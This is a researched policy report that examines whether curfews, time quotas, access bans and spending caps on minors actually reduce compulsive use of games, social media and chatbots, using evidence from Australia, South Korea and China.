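# Do Time Limits and Spending Limits on Minors Work for Compulsive Digital Products?

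## The kinds of restriction and what it means for one to work

Governments and companies have tried for more than a decade to protect minors from digital products that some struggle to put down, by limiting when minors may use them, for how long, or how much money they may spend. South Korea kept under-16s out of online games overnight from 2011 to 2021. China tightened its limits on minors' gaming in 2019 and again in 2021. Since December 2025, Australian law has required social media companies such as TikTok and Instagram to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Lawmakers in the United States now want to extend this approach to AI. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by Alex Ambrose of ITIF, a think tank that opposes most such mandates, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. It also describes federal bills that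 would set time limits for young children or bar minors from AI companions.

In this report, a minor is a person under 18, unless the rule under discussion sets another age. Compulsive use is use that a person finds hard to stop even though it harms them. The term describes behaviour and is not a medical diagnosis.

### Products and restrictions

Online games connect players over the internet. Many are free to start and earn money from purchases inside the game, and their makers use daily log-in bonuses and season passes (rewards for steady play over a long period) to bring players back. A loot box is a video game item that the player buys without knowing which reward it holds. It counts as paid if the player spends real money on it, either directly or through a game currency. Social media are platforms where people post, watch and respond to each other's content.

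A companion chatbot is an AI system that users talk to as a friend, partner or character. Character.AI is a well-known example. People can also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT this way, although Ambrose points out that their makers did not design them for it. In agentic shopping, an AI agent searches for goods, chooses among them and may pay on the user's behalf. The worry with agentic shopping is mostly about money, since the user spends very little time on the purchase.

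| Restriction | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curfew | Blocks use during fixed hours | South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. |
| Time quota | Limits total use per day or week | From 2019 China allowed minors 1.5 hours of online gaming on a weekday and 3 hours on a public holiday |
| Access ban | Keeps minors off a product or feature altogether | Australia's rule against social media accounts for under-16s |
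| Spending cap | Limits what a minor may pay per purchase or per month | China caps minors' payments in online games |
| Probability disclosure | Obliges companies to publish the chance of getting each loot box reward | China requires game companies to publish these odds |

Actual rules often combine these. China's 2021 rule allows minors to play online games only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays (Xiao 2021, *People's Republic of China Legal Update*). This is both a quota of three hours in an ordinary week and a curfew covering every other hour. A curfew protects sleep, but one that starts at midnight still lets a child play from lunch until 11 p.m. A quota limits how much time gaming takes from other activities, whatever the hour. Xiao adds that nobody knows whether minors would have done better if they could use the three hours whenever they liked,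 for instance in one long session that fitted around schoolwork.

Unlike the other restrictions, probability disclosure does not limit time or spending. It depends on buyers reading the odds and reconsidering the purchase.

### Four links between a rule and its purpose

For a restriction to do what its authors wanted, four things have to hold:

1. Companies comply, meaning that they do what the rule requires.
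2. Minors cannot easily circumvent the rule, for example with a parent's account.
3. Minors do not simply substitute another product that the rule does not cover.
4. The fall in use or spending improves what the rule was for, whether that is sleep, schoolwork, mental health or the family's finances.

A limit can lose most of its effect through several partial failures, even if none of them is complete. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quota should cut a child's gaming by 60 minutes a day. If companies apply it to only 80% of play, half of the affected play continues through a parent's login, and half of the time saved goes into a different game, the child's gaming falls by 60 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12 minutes. That reduction may or may not be enough to change how the child sleeps.

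Early figures from Australia illustrate these links. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the account ban began and again about three months after. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share using such a platform fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because the law covers only accounts and several platforms can be watched without logging in.

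Most of the failures came at the first link. Half of the children who still held an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Over a third had listed their age as 16 or above, while fewer had help from parents or used a VPN (software that hides a user's location). As eSafety observes, children have little need of workarounds when nobody is stopping them, so the results of a weakly enforced rule are almost no evidence of how minors would respond to a strict one. A company's failure to comply can also be hard to distinguish from circumvention by children. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), an update on enforcement, reports that some platforms had let under-16s repeat the same age check until it returned a result of 16 or over. The children were evading the rule, but they could do so only because the companies allowed retries.

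There were also signs of substitution. Children reported using messaging services and online video games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. How much this matters depends on the new product. A child may be better off replacing an hour of video feeds with an hour of messaging classmates, but probably not with an hour of another feed. On the fourth link, most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, though so many accounts were still open that the ban had had little chance to affect it.

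A rule can also do damage that the four links don't cover. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3% over the same months, which is a bad result for a child-protection law if it lasts. Later sections test each case against the four links and look for such side effects.

### Age assurance

Some rules, such as Belgium's ban on paid loot boxes, apply to adults as well as children, and a company that publishes its odds publishes them to all buyers. But a rule that applies only to minors requires the company to find out which of its users are minors, which means checking adults too. China's 2019 rules let players try a game for up to an hour without verifying their identity. Its 2021 rules ended that exception, so players of all ages must now verify who they are.

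Age assurance covers methods of establishing a user's age. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), sorts them into verification, estimation and inference, and the industry's trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association, defines each. Verification calculates age from a confirmed date of birth, typically on a passport or identity card. Estimation predicts age from a person's features, most often from a selfie. Inference uses circumstantial signals such as school enrolment, financial transactions or patterns of activity. OpenAI uses inference to decide which ChatGPT users should get its under-18 settings, drawing on signals that include how long an account has existed and what times of day its owner is active. Ticking a box or typing in a date of birth does not count as age assurance.

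The methods trade accuracy against intrusion. Before its social media ban took effect, the Australian government paid for a trial of products from 48 suppliers, run by the Age Check Certification Scheme. The scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) concludes that age assurance is feasible but that no single method suits every use. Its *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) shows how hard it is to enforce an exact age limit by estimating age from a photograph. Testers set a limit of 16 and pooled the results of six suppliers, leaving out two that had done consistently badly. The software wrongly passed 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and a quarter of children under 13. The report gives the share of 16-year-olds wrongly refused as 13.9% in its results table and 8.5% in its text.

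Companies can reduce such errors by passing only users whom the software places well above the limit, refusing those it places well below, and sending everyone in between to a stronger check such as an identity document. In the trial, this uncertain range extended two to three years on either side of the limit. With a limit of 16, wrongful passes came close to zero only at an estimated age of 19 or 20, so a company that sets the bar there will have to ask many genuine 16- and 17-year-olds for further proof, which some of them will not have. The checks also reduce privacy, for adults as well as minors. The testers found some suppliers building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age, which meant keeping data that would otherwise not be needed.

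Even a perfect age check establishes only the age of the person who took it. Xiao reports that Chinese children have used adult accounts that their parents handed over or forgot to log out of, as well as verified accounts sold online. Some game companies responded by scanning players' faces at log-in and again during play. Enforcing a rule for minors therefore requires knowing who is using the phone now, as well as who opened the account.

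### Measuring the effect of a rule

To tell whether a rule worked, a researcher needs some idea of what would have happened without it. The Australian survey compares children before and after the ban, but other things changed in between. The children were several months older, and children tend to use more social media as they grow up. The first survey ran in November and December, at the end of the Australian school year, and the second in March and April, during or just after the first term. These differences could easily explain a small change in mood or sleep, but they would not easily explain a fall in accounts as sharp as the one the regulator found.

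Difference-in-differences deals with part of this problem. It takes the change in the group that the rule covers and subtracts the change in a similar group that it does not cover. Imagine a country that introduces a midnight gaming curfew for under-16s. Before the curfew, 15-year-olds sleep 430 minutes a night on average, and a year later they sleep 442. A simple comparison credits the curfew with 12 minutes. But 16-year-olds, whom the curfew leaves alone, have gone from 390 minutes to 399 over the same year, because schools began to open later in the morning. The estimate is then

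(442 − 430) − (399 − 390) = 12 − 9 = 3 minutes.

Nine of the 12 minutes are due to the school timetable. The older group slept less to begin with, but that does not matter because the method compares changes rather than levels.

The calculation is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the curfew, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, which is reassuring if they did, but they cannot observe what would have happened without the curfew in the year being studied. If a new exam kept 16-year-olds up late that year, the curfew would appear to have added more sleep than it did.

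The comparison group must also be unaffected by the rule, which is often not the case with online products. Some 16-year-olds will log off at midnight because their younger teammates have gone, and some will fail an age check by mistake. Both would tend to lengthen the older group's sleep and make the curfew look less effective than it was. A 15-year-old who keeps playing on a parent's account still counts as covered, so the result measures the effect of the rule as companies and families applied it, which is usually what a government wants to know.

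Even when the assumption holds, an estimate of 3 minutes does not show why the effect was so small. Perhaps few children stopped playing, or perhaps they stopped but lay awake watching videos. The estimate is also an average. A curfew that gave one child in 50 an extra two and a half hours of sleep and did nothing for the others would produce the same 3 minutes, and that child may be the one the law was meant to help.

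### The dispute over "addiction"

Of these products, which politicians and parents often call addictive, only video games have a formal medical diagnosis. The World Health Organization (WHO) added gaming disorder to the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases, which its member states adopted in May 2019. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the disorder as impaired control over gaming, growing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued or escalating play despite negative consequences. The pattern must seriously impair the person's family, school, work or other areas of life, so long hours alone are not enough, and it would normally have lasted at least 12 months. The diagnosis covers online and offline games but not social media or chatbots, and WHO notes that the disorder affects only a small proportion of players.

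*Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) reports that most clinicians supported the gaming disorder category, while the games industry and a number of media psychologists thought the evidence too weak. Brain studies support the clinicians' view, since they find patterns in people with the disorder that resemble those in gambling and drug addiction. But one study followed people with the diagnosis for a year and found that it had changed for 60% of them, though many participants had mild cases.

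Social media addiction has no agreed diagnosis, and the dispute over it has reached the courts. *Meta, YouTube found liable in US social media addiction case* (Janjevic, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California jury found the two companies liable for harming a young woman by designing their platforms to be addictive. The psychiatrist Anna Lembke, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, argues in Fortune (2026) that compulsive use of technology acts on the brain's reward circuits much as drugs do. In a separate trial in New Mexico, Meta's lawyer told jurors that "social media addiction is not a thing" because the American diagnostic manual does not list it, according to Engadget. That argument is weak by itself, since the manual's last full edition dates from 2013. Dar Meshi, who studies social media use at Michigan State University, gives a better reason for caution in commentary excerpted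 in Neuroscience News' *Is Social Media Addiction a Clinical Reality?* (2026), writing that most of the research, including his own, shows correlation and not cause. Anderson and Wood, whose study Nature Asia (2025) summarises, also found that talk of addiction may lead Instagram users to overestimate how addicted they are.

The debate over whether chatbots are addictive has only begun. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) treats heavy use as a behavioural addiction in the form of escapist roleplay, attachment to a companion or endless questioning. Ambrose, writing for ITIF, disagrees and argues that the research does not support calling it an addiction.

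For the rules, what problem gaming is called matters less than whether it causes other conditions or results from them. Musetti and colleagues describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore in which Ferguson and colleagues concluded that problem gaming is better understood as a consequence of other conditions, notably low mood and attention deficit disorders, than as an illness of its own. If that is right, a child who plays to escape a low mood will still feel low when the game shuts down at midnight, so a limit on hours could succeed at the first three links and fail at the fourth.

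## South Korea's midnight gaming curfew, 2011 to 2021

South Korea's curfew on online games lasted just over ten years. In that time, researchers compared the children it covered with slightly older children who were exempt, and the public, the ministries and finally the legislature turned against it.

### What the law required

Legislators first proposed a curfew in 2005, and *Korean Regulation of the Shutdown Law* (Mielewczyk, 2022) counts four failed attempts before one succeeded in 2011. Two ministries had to agree on it: the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family, which is responsible for protecting young people, and the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, which promotes the games industry. *Status and Problems of Online Game Regulations for Juvenile Protection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2015) reports that the culture ministry asked companies in 2009 to limit adolescents' hours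 voluntarily, but too few took part. The bill passed only after its sponsors lowered the age limit from 19 to 16. The law took effect on 20 November 2011.

The *Youth Protection Act* (official English translation, KLRI, 2014) forbade companies to offer internet games to children under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. It defined an internet game as one that a company provides in real time over a telecommunications network, so the curfew did not cover offline games. The duty applied only to companies, and neither children who played during the curfew nor parents who let them faced a penalty. A person who broke the rule on a company's behalf risked up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won, and the company could also be fined unless it had taken proper care to prevent the breach. *Kids, No Phones at the Dinner Table* (Craven, 2024) gives the maximum fine as 20 million won (just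 under US$15,300), which is twice the amount in the Act.

Companies enforced the curfew through the resident registration number, which the state gives to every citizen and which contains the holder's date of birth. Players of all ages had to supply this number, so a game could log out everyone under 16 at midnight. Koreans nicknamed the rule the "Cinderella law". This was much stronger age assurance than asking players to type in a birthday, and it cost companies little because the country's game ratings already required them to check ages. But the check did not verify that the person playing was the number's holder.

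Mobile games were exempt, which mattered less in 2011 than it would later. Kim and colleagues cite an industry white paper from that year in which 67.1% of players named online games as their favourite kind and 15.3% named mobile games, up from 8.4% the year before. The Act required the two ministries to review every two years whether the curfew covered the right games, with the first review due by November 2012. Mobile games were still exempt in 2021.

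In January 2012 a second system started under a different law, the Game Industry Promotion Act. This parental-choice system lets minors under 18 or their guardians tell a game company to block certain hours or cap daily playing time, and the company must comply. Companies must also obtain a guardian's consent when a minor joins, show warnings about excessive play and display how long the player has been online. For the next ten years, a 15-year-old was subject to both the compulsory curfew and any optional limits, while a 17-year-old was subject only to the optional limits.

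### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Opponents went to court before the curfew began. Game Developer reported in 2011 that Cultural Action, a civic group, had filed a constitutional complaint on behalf of students and their parents. The games industry's trade association filed another. On 24 April 2014 the Constitutional Court upheld the law by seven votes to two (*A study on forced shutdown system and trends in legislation*, 2015).

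The Court accepted that the curfew restricted parents' right to decide how to raise their children, game companies' freedom of occupation, and minors' freedom of action, which is part of the constitutional right to pursue happiness. It weighed these restrictions against Article 34 of the Constitution, which obliges the state to adopt policies for the welfare of the young. According to Craven, the majority considered the restrictions minor and less important than preventing the harm that excessive gaming may do to children's development and later economic contribution. Justices Kim Chang-jong and Cho Yong-ho dissented because they thought families and game companies should deal with excessive gaming themselves.

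Korean courts decide such cases with a four-part test. A restriction must have a legitimate purpose, be a suitable means to it, restrict rights no more than necessary, and bring a public benefit that outweighs the private loss. In a defence of the curfew written before the ruling, Kim and colleagues applied each part of the test. Two of their arguments bear on whether any such rule can work.

One objection to the curfew was that children would simply use a parent's or older sibling's identity. Kim and colleagues replied that children do the same to get into adult websites, and nobody concludes that those sites should drop their age limits. They also thought that the effort of borrowing an identity, and the awareness of breaking a rule, would deter some children. This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't establish how many children would be deterred.

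The curfew's opponents could present the parental-choice system as a milder way to reach the same end. Kim and colleagues pointed to a 2011 government survey that found higher rates of internet addiction among children in low-income, single-parent, multicultural and dual-income families. Parents in those homes have the least time to supervise and are the least likely to hear about an optional system and apply to it. A compulsory rule covers their children anyway. This is the best reason to prefer compulsion, and the repeal did not address it.

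In the same article, Kim and colleagues argued that the curfew restricted parents only slightly, because any parent who disagreed with it could let a child play on the parent's own ID and password. This made the law easier to defend in court, but it also made the curfew much easier for families to get around.

The ruling drew jokes and mockery online, as well as concern about students' rights, according to Global Voices' *South Korea's Late Night Gaming Ban for Kids Ruled Constitutional* (2014). That September the government announced that parents would be able to lift the curfew for their own children. Craven treats this exception as law, but it probably never came into force, because a member of the National Assembly was still proposing it in a bill in July 2021.

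### Effects on internet use, addiction and sleep

*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) is the most thorough evaluation. It uses answers from 243,957 adolescents to the Korea Youth Risk Behavior Web-based Survey, a national health questionnaire, from 2011 to 2015. Of these, 142,329 were 15 or younger, the group the curfew covered, and 101,628 were 16 or older. The study uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares how each group's answers changed from the 2011 baseline.

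| Year | Estimated effect on daily internet use | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.6 minutes less | 0.001 |
| 2013 | 3.2 minutes less | 0.011 |
| 2014 | 1.1 minutes less | 0.384 |
| 2015 | 2.2 minutes more | 0.107 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the curfew had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, the small falls in 2012 and 2013 are unlikely to be chance, but the figures for 2014 and 2015 could easily be. Choi and colleagues found no change in internet addiction or hours of sleep, the two things the law was meant to improve. Girls, adolescents with low grades and adolescents who exercised little reduced their internet use more at first and for longer. The researchers called the overall effect "practically insignificant" and advised governments to try something else.

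Time online fell by an average of 3.6 minutes a day in 2012, but that average includes many children who never played at night. In the white paper that Kim and colleagues cite, only 10.2% of children aged 9 to 14 played games at any time between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. If that tenth of children accounted for the whole fall, each of them spent about 36 minutes less online every day, which a parent would notice. The reduction had disappeared by 2014, however, and even in the first two years it brought no measurable gain in sleep.

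The study could also have missed a real change, because the survey measured all internet use, not just gaming after midnight. A boy who used to play from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. and now plays from 10 p.m. to midnight goes to bed an hour earlier, as the law intended, but spends just as long online. A girl who replaced an hour of gaming after midnight with an hour of videos also spends just as long online, although the curfew achieved nothing for her. Only the boy sleeps more, and average sleep would rise if there were enough children like him. The study found no change in sleep, which counts against the idea that many children played earlier.

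Two further problems affect the later years most. The curfew began in late November 2011, so the data include only one baseline year, which is too few to check whether the two age groups had been following parallel trends. If younger adolescents were catching up with older ones in smartphone ownership, their time online would have grown faster with or without a curfew. The comparison group also changed as children grew up. A 17-year-old surveyed in 2015 had been 13 when the curfew started and had lived under it for more than two years. If the rule taught children to stop at midnight and the habit lasted, the older group would also have benefited by then, and the estimate would have drifted towards zero. It seems more likely that the effect faded, since a lasting habit should have shown up somewhere in the sleep results, but the study's data are not enough to confirm this.

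Fewer studies have measured game time. Choi and Seo (2014), in *Study on the Perception Changes of Shut down Policy*, describe a difference-in-differences analysis by Park, Koh and Park (2013) of how long adolescents played online games. Play among under-16s fell by about 18 minutes on weekdays and 20 minutes at weekends. These falls are much larger than those Choi and colleagues found for internet use, but they were not statistically significant, so the data are also consistent with no effect. A 2012 survey for the gender equality ministry reported that adolescents were playing less, but Choi and Seo give it little weight because it did not test whether the difference was more than chance.

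The evidence on play between midnight and 6 a.m., which the law banned, is even thinner. In *Time for game regulation to be revised*, a commentary for the Korea Times, the reporter Kim (2021) writes that surveys showed hardly any fall in the time minors spent playing during the banned hours, but does not name the surveys. TechSpot's *Korea bans kids from late night gaming, they don't listen* reported that barely a month after the law took effect, a panel commissioned by This Is Game, a Korean industry news site, called its impact "nominal". Neither is a proper measurement, and the trade press had reasons to dislike the curfew, but both are consistent with the sleep figures.

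### How children got round it

The simplest way around the curfew was to use a parent's resident registration number. Minors could also use an account in somebody else's name or play on an overseas server, which had no Korean identity check. Han, in *The Spark of 'Shutdown System Abolition' Ignited by Minecraft*, quotes Hwang Yong-seok, a media scholar at Konkuk University, who argued that blocking access does not work for a product with a borderless global network. South Korea had a warning from Thailand, which in 2003 asked game companies to shut out under-18s from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Kim and colleagues report that the Thai scheme soon existed in name only, because companies struggled to verify users and adolescents easily borrowed other people's identities. South Korea backed its curfew with a proper identity system and criminal penalties, but minors could still get around it the same way.

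No source gives a reliable figure for how many children got around the curfew, so it is impossible to say how much of its weakness came from circumvention and how much from children who obeyed it and switched to another screen.

Substitution was easy and became easier every year. Children could legally play mobile games during the curfew, and by 2021 most minors had a smartphone. They could also watch videos or use social media, which the law had never covered. Kim and colleagues had expected little substitution, because they thought under-16s would not easily find anything as absorbing as real-time online games, where players compete and cooperate in a world that never stops. That was a reasonable guess in 2011, before short-video feeds and multiplayer phone games were common, but it was wrong by the end of the decade. The government gave the move to phones and video as its main reason for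 abolishing the curfew.

In *A Study on the Effects of Internet Games Shutdown Policy in Korea*, Jeon argues that a causal link between internet games and addiction is hard to prove, and concludes that a shutdown policy cannot prevent addiction by itself.

### Public support

Choi and Seo asked gamers and non-gamers the same questions in November 2011, 2012 and 2013. They surveyed gamers at G-Star, a large games fair, and non-gamers among residents and passers-by in Seoul, Busan and other cities. On a scale from 1 (against) to 5 (in favour), where 3 is neutral, non-gamers' average approval of the curfew fell from 3.45 to 3.20 and then to 3.08, while gamers' average went from 2.44 in 2011 to 2.25 in 2013.

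Approval probably fell less between 2012 and 2013 than the surveys suggest. More than half of the non-gamers surveyed in 2012 were 30 or older, compared with only about one in nine in 2013, so the third survey included far fewer people likely to be parents. The drop from 2011 to 2012 is more trustworthy, because approval fell even though the non-gamers in the second survey were older than those in the first.

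Even in 2011, when non-gamers still approved of the law, they gave it only 2.26 on whether it would stop play after midnight and 2.61 on whether it would solve game addiction. Many people seem to have supported the curfew for its aim without expecting it to work. Kim and colleagues cite a survey with a much more favorable result, in which 72.3% of teachers and 61.8% of parents called the curfew effective or very effective at preventing game addiction, but only 45.3% of minors, who knew best what went on after midnight, did so. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, and teachers and parents may have been crediting the law with what they hoped it would do.

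### The cost to the industry, and Minecraft

The games industry complained that the curfew cost it money and made games look harmful. *A study on forced shutdown system and trends in legislation* says that the domestic games market shrank by about 1 trillion won after the curfew began, more than a tenth of its 2011 size. The curfew can hardly account for most of that, because it covered only six hours of the night for one age group, few of whom were playing then. Kim and colleagues said that if the industry really did lose large sums because under-16s could not play between midnight and 6 a.m., this would prove how badly the country needed the law.

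The better-founded complaint was that some companies found it cheaper to exclude minors than to apply the rule. A Korean company with registration numbers on file could log out only the under-16s, but a foreign company with one worldwide account system didn't have those numbers. *South Korea's Shutdown Law Goes Into Effect* (Caoili, 2011) reported this problem at console services such as Sony's in the week the curfew started. It was unclear from the beginning whether the curfew covered consoles, since the Act's definition of an internet game didn't mention devices, while press reports listed console games among the exceptions.

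Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks, turned this into a national argument. Its owner, Microsoft, began moving players to Microsoft accounts in October 2020. According to Lee's *'Chotongryeong Game' Minecraft, Rated 19+ Released*, the company would have had to run a separate server for young Koreans to comply with the curfew, and it accepted only adults because it decided that this would be too much cost and trouble. A game suitable for children of 7 and over thus became adults-only in South Korea and nowhere else. A curfew of six hours a night for under-16s had led to an all-day ban for everyone under 19.

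The timing was embarrassing for the government because on Children's Day in May 2020 the Blue House, then the president's office, had invited children to visit a Minecraft copy of itself. By July 2021 about 20,000 people had signed a petition to the same office to abolish the curfew, and members of both main parties had introduced bills. One would have repealed the curfew, another would have let parents request an exemption, and a third would have exempted under-16s who played e-sports. Ten Minecraft communities demanded either full repeal or a curfew that applied only when a guardian requested it.

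Companies obeyed the law in a way that harmed the children it was meant to protect, most of whom had no problem with gaming. Companies that lack good age data can face much higher costs in following such a rule. Microsoft decided that serving young Koreans was not worth the expense, and other companies may well decide the same about other small markets.

### Repeal and the parental-choice system

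In August 2021 the government announced that it would end the curfew. Bahk reports the ministries' reasons in *Korea to lift game curfew for children*. In a joint statement, the education, culture and family ministries said that many children now played mobile games, which the curfew did not cover, and that children mainly used the internet for video and social media. They added that most advanced countries left the matter to individuals or parents. They also conceded that a limit the state imposed unilaterally could infringe children's right to self-determination, an argument much closer to that of the dissenting justices in 2014 than to the majority's.

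That was a considerable change for the gender equality ministry, which had sponsored the law. KEI, the Korea Economic Institute of America, links it to a shift in the public debate, which gave more weight to teenagers' wish to decide for themselves and to parents' right to set their own rules. After that shift, two other ministries adopted the culture ministry's position. The ministries argued that technology had overtaken the law. They did not say that the curfew had failed to improve sleep, which was the most relevant research finding. Their argument is true but incomplete, because the curfew's effect on internet use had already disappeared by 2014, seven years before the announcement.

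The National Assembly passed the repeal on 11 November 2021, and the curfew ended on 1 January 2022, according to ungovr's *South Korea*, a summary of the country's age-verification laws. Minecraft readmitted minors that April if they verified their identity through a phone app called PASS and had a guardian's permission. KLRI's current text of the Youth Protection Act lists Article 26, the curfew, as deleted. The neighbouring articles still require companies to get a parent's consent before an under-16 joins a game and to tell parents about its rating, charges and hours.

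The parental-choice system is now the only limit on gaming time in South Korean law. It avoids the curfew's main faults because it can restrict the afternoon as well as the night, families who see no problem can ignore it, and a parent who asks for a limit has less reason to lend a child an adult account. Its weakness, which Kim and colleagues identified, is that it does nothing for a child whose parents do not know about it, do not have time for it or do not mind how much the child plays. How much this matters depends on how many families use the system, but neither the ministries' repeal announcement nor ungovr's summary, last reviewed in July 2026, gives a number. The education ministry promised to teach parents and teachers about game use, and the trade association said it would make the existing controls better known, which suggests that many parents had not heard of them.

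No one appears to have published a study of what happened after the repeal. Such a study would not be difficult, because children under 16 regained six hours of gaming access a night on a known date while 16- and 17-year-olds saw no change. A researcher could run the comparison of Choi and colleagues in reverse. If the curfew had been protecting sleep, the younger group's sleep should have worsened relative to the older group's from 2022.

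Identity checks continued after the curfew ended because the parental-choice system also needs them. In November 2025 the Constitutional Court again upheld the duty of online game companies to verify every user. *Minors' Digital Rights Trapped in State Paternalism* (2026), by Open Net Korea, a digital rights group that opposes the decision, summarises both sides. The majority held that companies cannot in practice establish ages online without such checks, and that verifying once at registration is not much of a barrier. It also cited the WHO's recognition of gaming disorder. The dissent replied that nobody has shown that excessive gaming directly causes the harms attributed to it, and that identity checks make it possible to monitor every player, including adults. It suggested that companies could confirm only a name and age, or run full checks only for games shown to put young people at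 risk.

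## China's limits on minors' gaming hours

China's limits are much stricter than South Korea's curfew was. They cover everyone under 18, restrict play during the day as well as at night, and apply to online games on phones and consoles, not just computers. Researchers have studied them using far more data, but the main studies seem at first to contradict each other.

### The rules of 2019 and 2021

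The Chinese government began trying to keep children away from games in 2000, when it restricted consoles and arcade machines. It later required online games to include "anti-addiction" software. In October 2019 the National Press and Publication Administration, which licenses games, limited minors' playing hours. From 1 November, minors could play online games for up to 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday, but not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The limits still allowed up to ten and a half hours of play in a week without public holidays.

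On 1 September 2021 the agency cut this to the present limit of 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, which is usually three hours a week. The agency said parents of children hooked on games had asked for tighter limits, according to China Services Info's *New curbs safeguard minors playing online games*. Neither rule covers offline games. The 2019 notice also capped minors' spending.

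### How companies enforce the limits

Companies check each player's real name and identity document against a national database. When a minor's time runs out, the game logs the account out until the next permitted hour. A company that fails to enforce these rules risks a fine or suspension of the licence it needs to sell games legally in China.

The 2021 rule is easier to enforce than the 2019 one. Under the 2019 rule, each company monitored the minors in its own games, so a child who had used up 90 minutes with one company could in principle switch to another. The 2021 rule sets a fixed hour for play, so companies don't need to share records because they all have to shut minors out at 9 p.m.

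In July 2021, Tencent, China's largest games company, began scanning the faces of people who played for long periods at night on accounts registered to adults, to catch children using a parent's login. It treated anyone who refused or failed the scan as a minor and logged them out. Children can still get past the scan with a relative's help. Varsity, a student magazine at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, interviewed a boy whose brother stays with him while he plays in case the game requires a face scan.

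Some children also get around the limits by renting accounts, using a VPN or switching their iPhone's region to Hong Kong or North America. When the government announced the 2021 rule, some users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, immediately predicted that children would use their parents' log-ins, according to the World Economic Forum's *What are the new video gaming restrictions for young people in China?* (2021).

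### Heavy play after the 2019 limits

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) used by far the most data. Unity, whose software many developers use to build games, provided records of 7 billion hours of play in China, from 11 weeks before the 2019 limits took effect to 11 weeks after. The records covered about 2.4 billion player profiles, more than China's population because each person has a separate profile for each game they play.

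The researchers defined heavy play as a profile being active for at least four hours a day on at least six days of a week. The share of profiles with heavy play in an average week rose from 0.77% before the limits to 0.88% after. The odds of heavy play (the chance that it occurs divided by the chance that it does not) rose by a factor of 1.14. With billions of records, even trivial changes are statistically significant, so the researchers had decided in advance to treat only a doubling of the odds as meaningful. They concluded that the limits had neither reduced nor increased heavy play.

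The threshold is just as demanding for decreases. Under the researchers' plan, an effect is meaningful if players were more than twice as likely to play heavily before the limits as after them. Heavy play would therefore have had to fall from 0.77% to less than about 0.39%. But the limits applied only to minors, and the records do not show players' ages.

Suppose that minors made up 15% of heavy players and that the limits stopped every one of them from playing heavily. The share of profiles with heavy play would then fall to

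0.77% × 0.85 = 0.65%.

This is a fall of 15%, but the test requires a fall of about 50%, so even a rule that worked perfectly would have counted as having no meaningful effect. The limits could have passed only if minors made up more than half of all heavy players. Nobody knows their share in these games, but Tencent said that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time in its games in China in September 2020. Ordinary variation would also have hidden a 15% fall. When the researchers compared single weeks before and after the limits, the odds ratio ranged from 0.61 to 1.68.

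Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of ages is a key limitation, but still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. They note that average playing time did not fall either, but rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours per profile per week. This average also combines minors and adults. If minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time in these games too, ending their play completely would have cut the average by only about six minutes a week, and slightly longer play by adults could have cancelled that out. Adults may well have played more, because heavy play also rose over the same weeks in many countries without such limits. It rose more in Belgium, Poland and Sweden than in China. Compared with the rest of East Asia, China showed no significant change.

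Even if these data had included players' ages, they would have missed much of the rule's intended effect. A child who cut back from three hours a day to 90 minutes never counted as a heavy player, and neither did one who split four hours a day between two games. Unity's records also come mainly from small developers, which are less able than Tencent to check identities and less likely to attract the regulator's attention. Some children may have moved to these developers' games from better-policed ones.

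The researchers repeated the analysis for the 2021 rule, again without data on players' ages, and found that the share of profiles with heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59%. Their study shows that heavy play did not fall sharply in one part of the games market, but it is very weak evidence about minors.

### Whether minors played less

Most studies that record age find that minors played less after 2021, but their estimates of the decline vary. The largest figure comes from Tencent, which reported that minors' playing time in its games had fallen by 88%. Tencent can count only the accounts it knows belong to minors, so when a child switches to a parent's account, that playing time is no longer counted. Tencent also had good reason to show the government a large fall.

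Surveys of children find a smaller change. In *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 2,715 minors, aged about 11 on average, how long they played before and after the 2021 rule. The average fell 28%, from 60 to 44 minutes a day. That is still about five hours a week, more than the three hours the law allows, yet 93.6% of the children said they kept to the rule. The researchers note that the reported time may include offline games, which are legal. If it does not, many of these children must have been breaking the rule without saying so.

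An industry survey also suggests a modest change. About 75% of minors played for less than three hours a week or not at all in 2022, up from 68% in 2021. The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) reports the later figure. About two-thirds of minors were already within the new limit in 2021, and about a quarter still exceeded it a year later.

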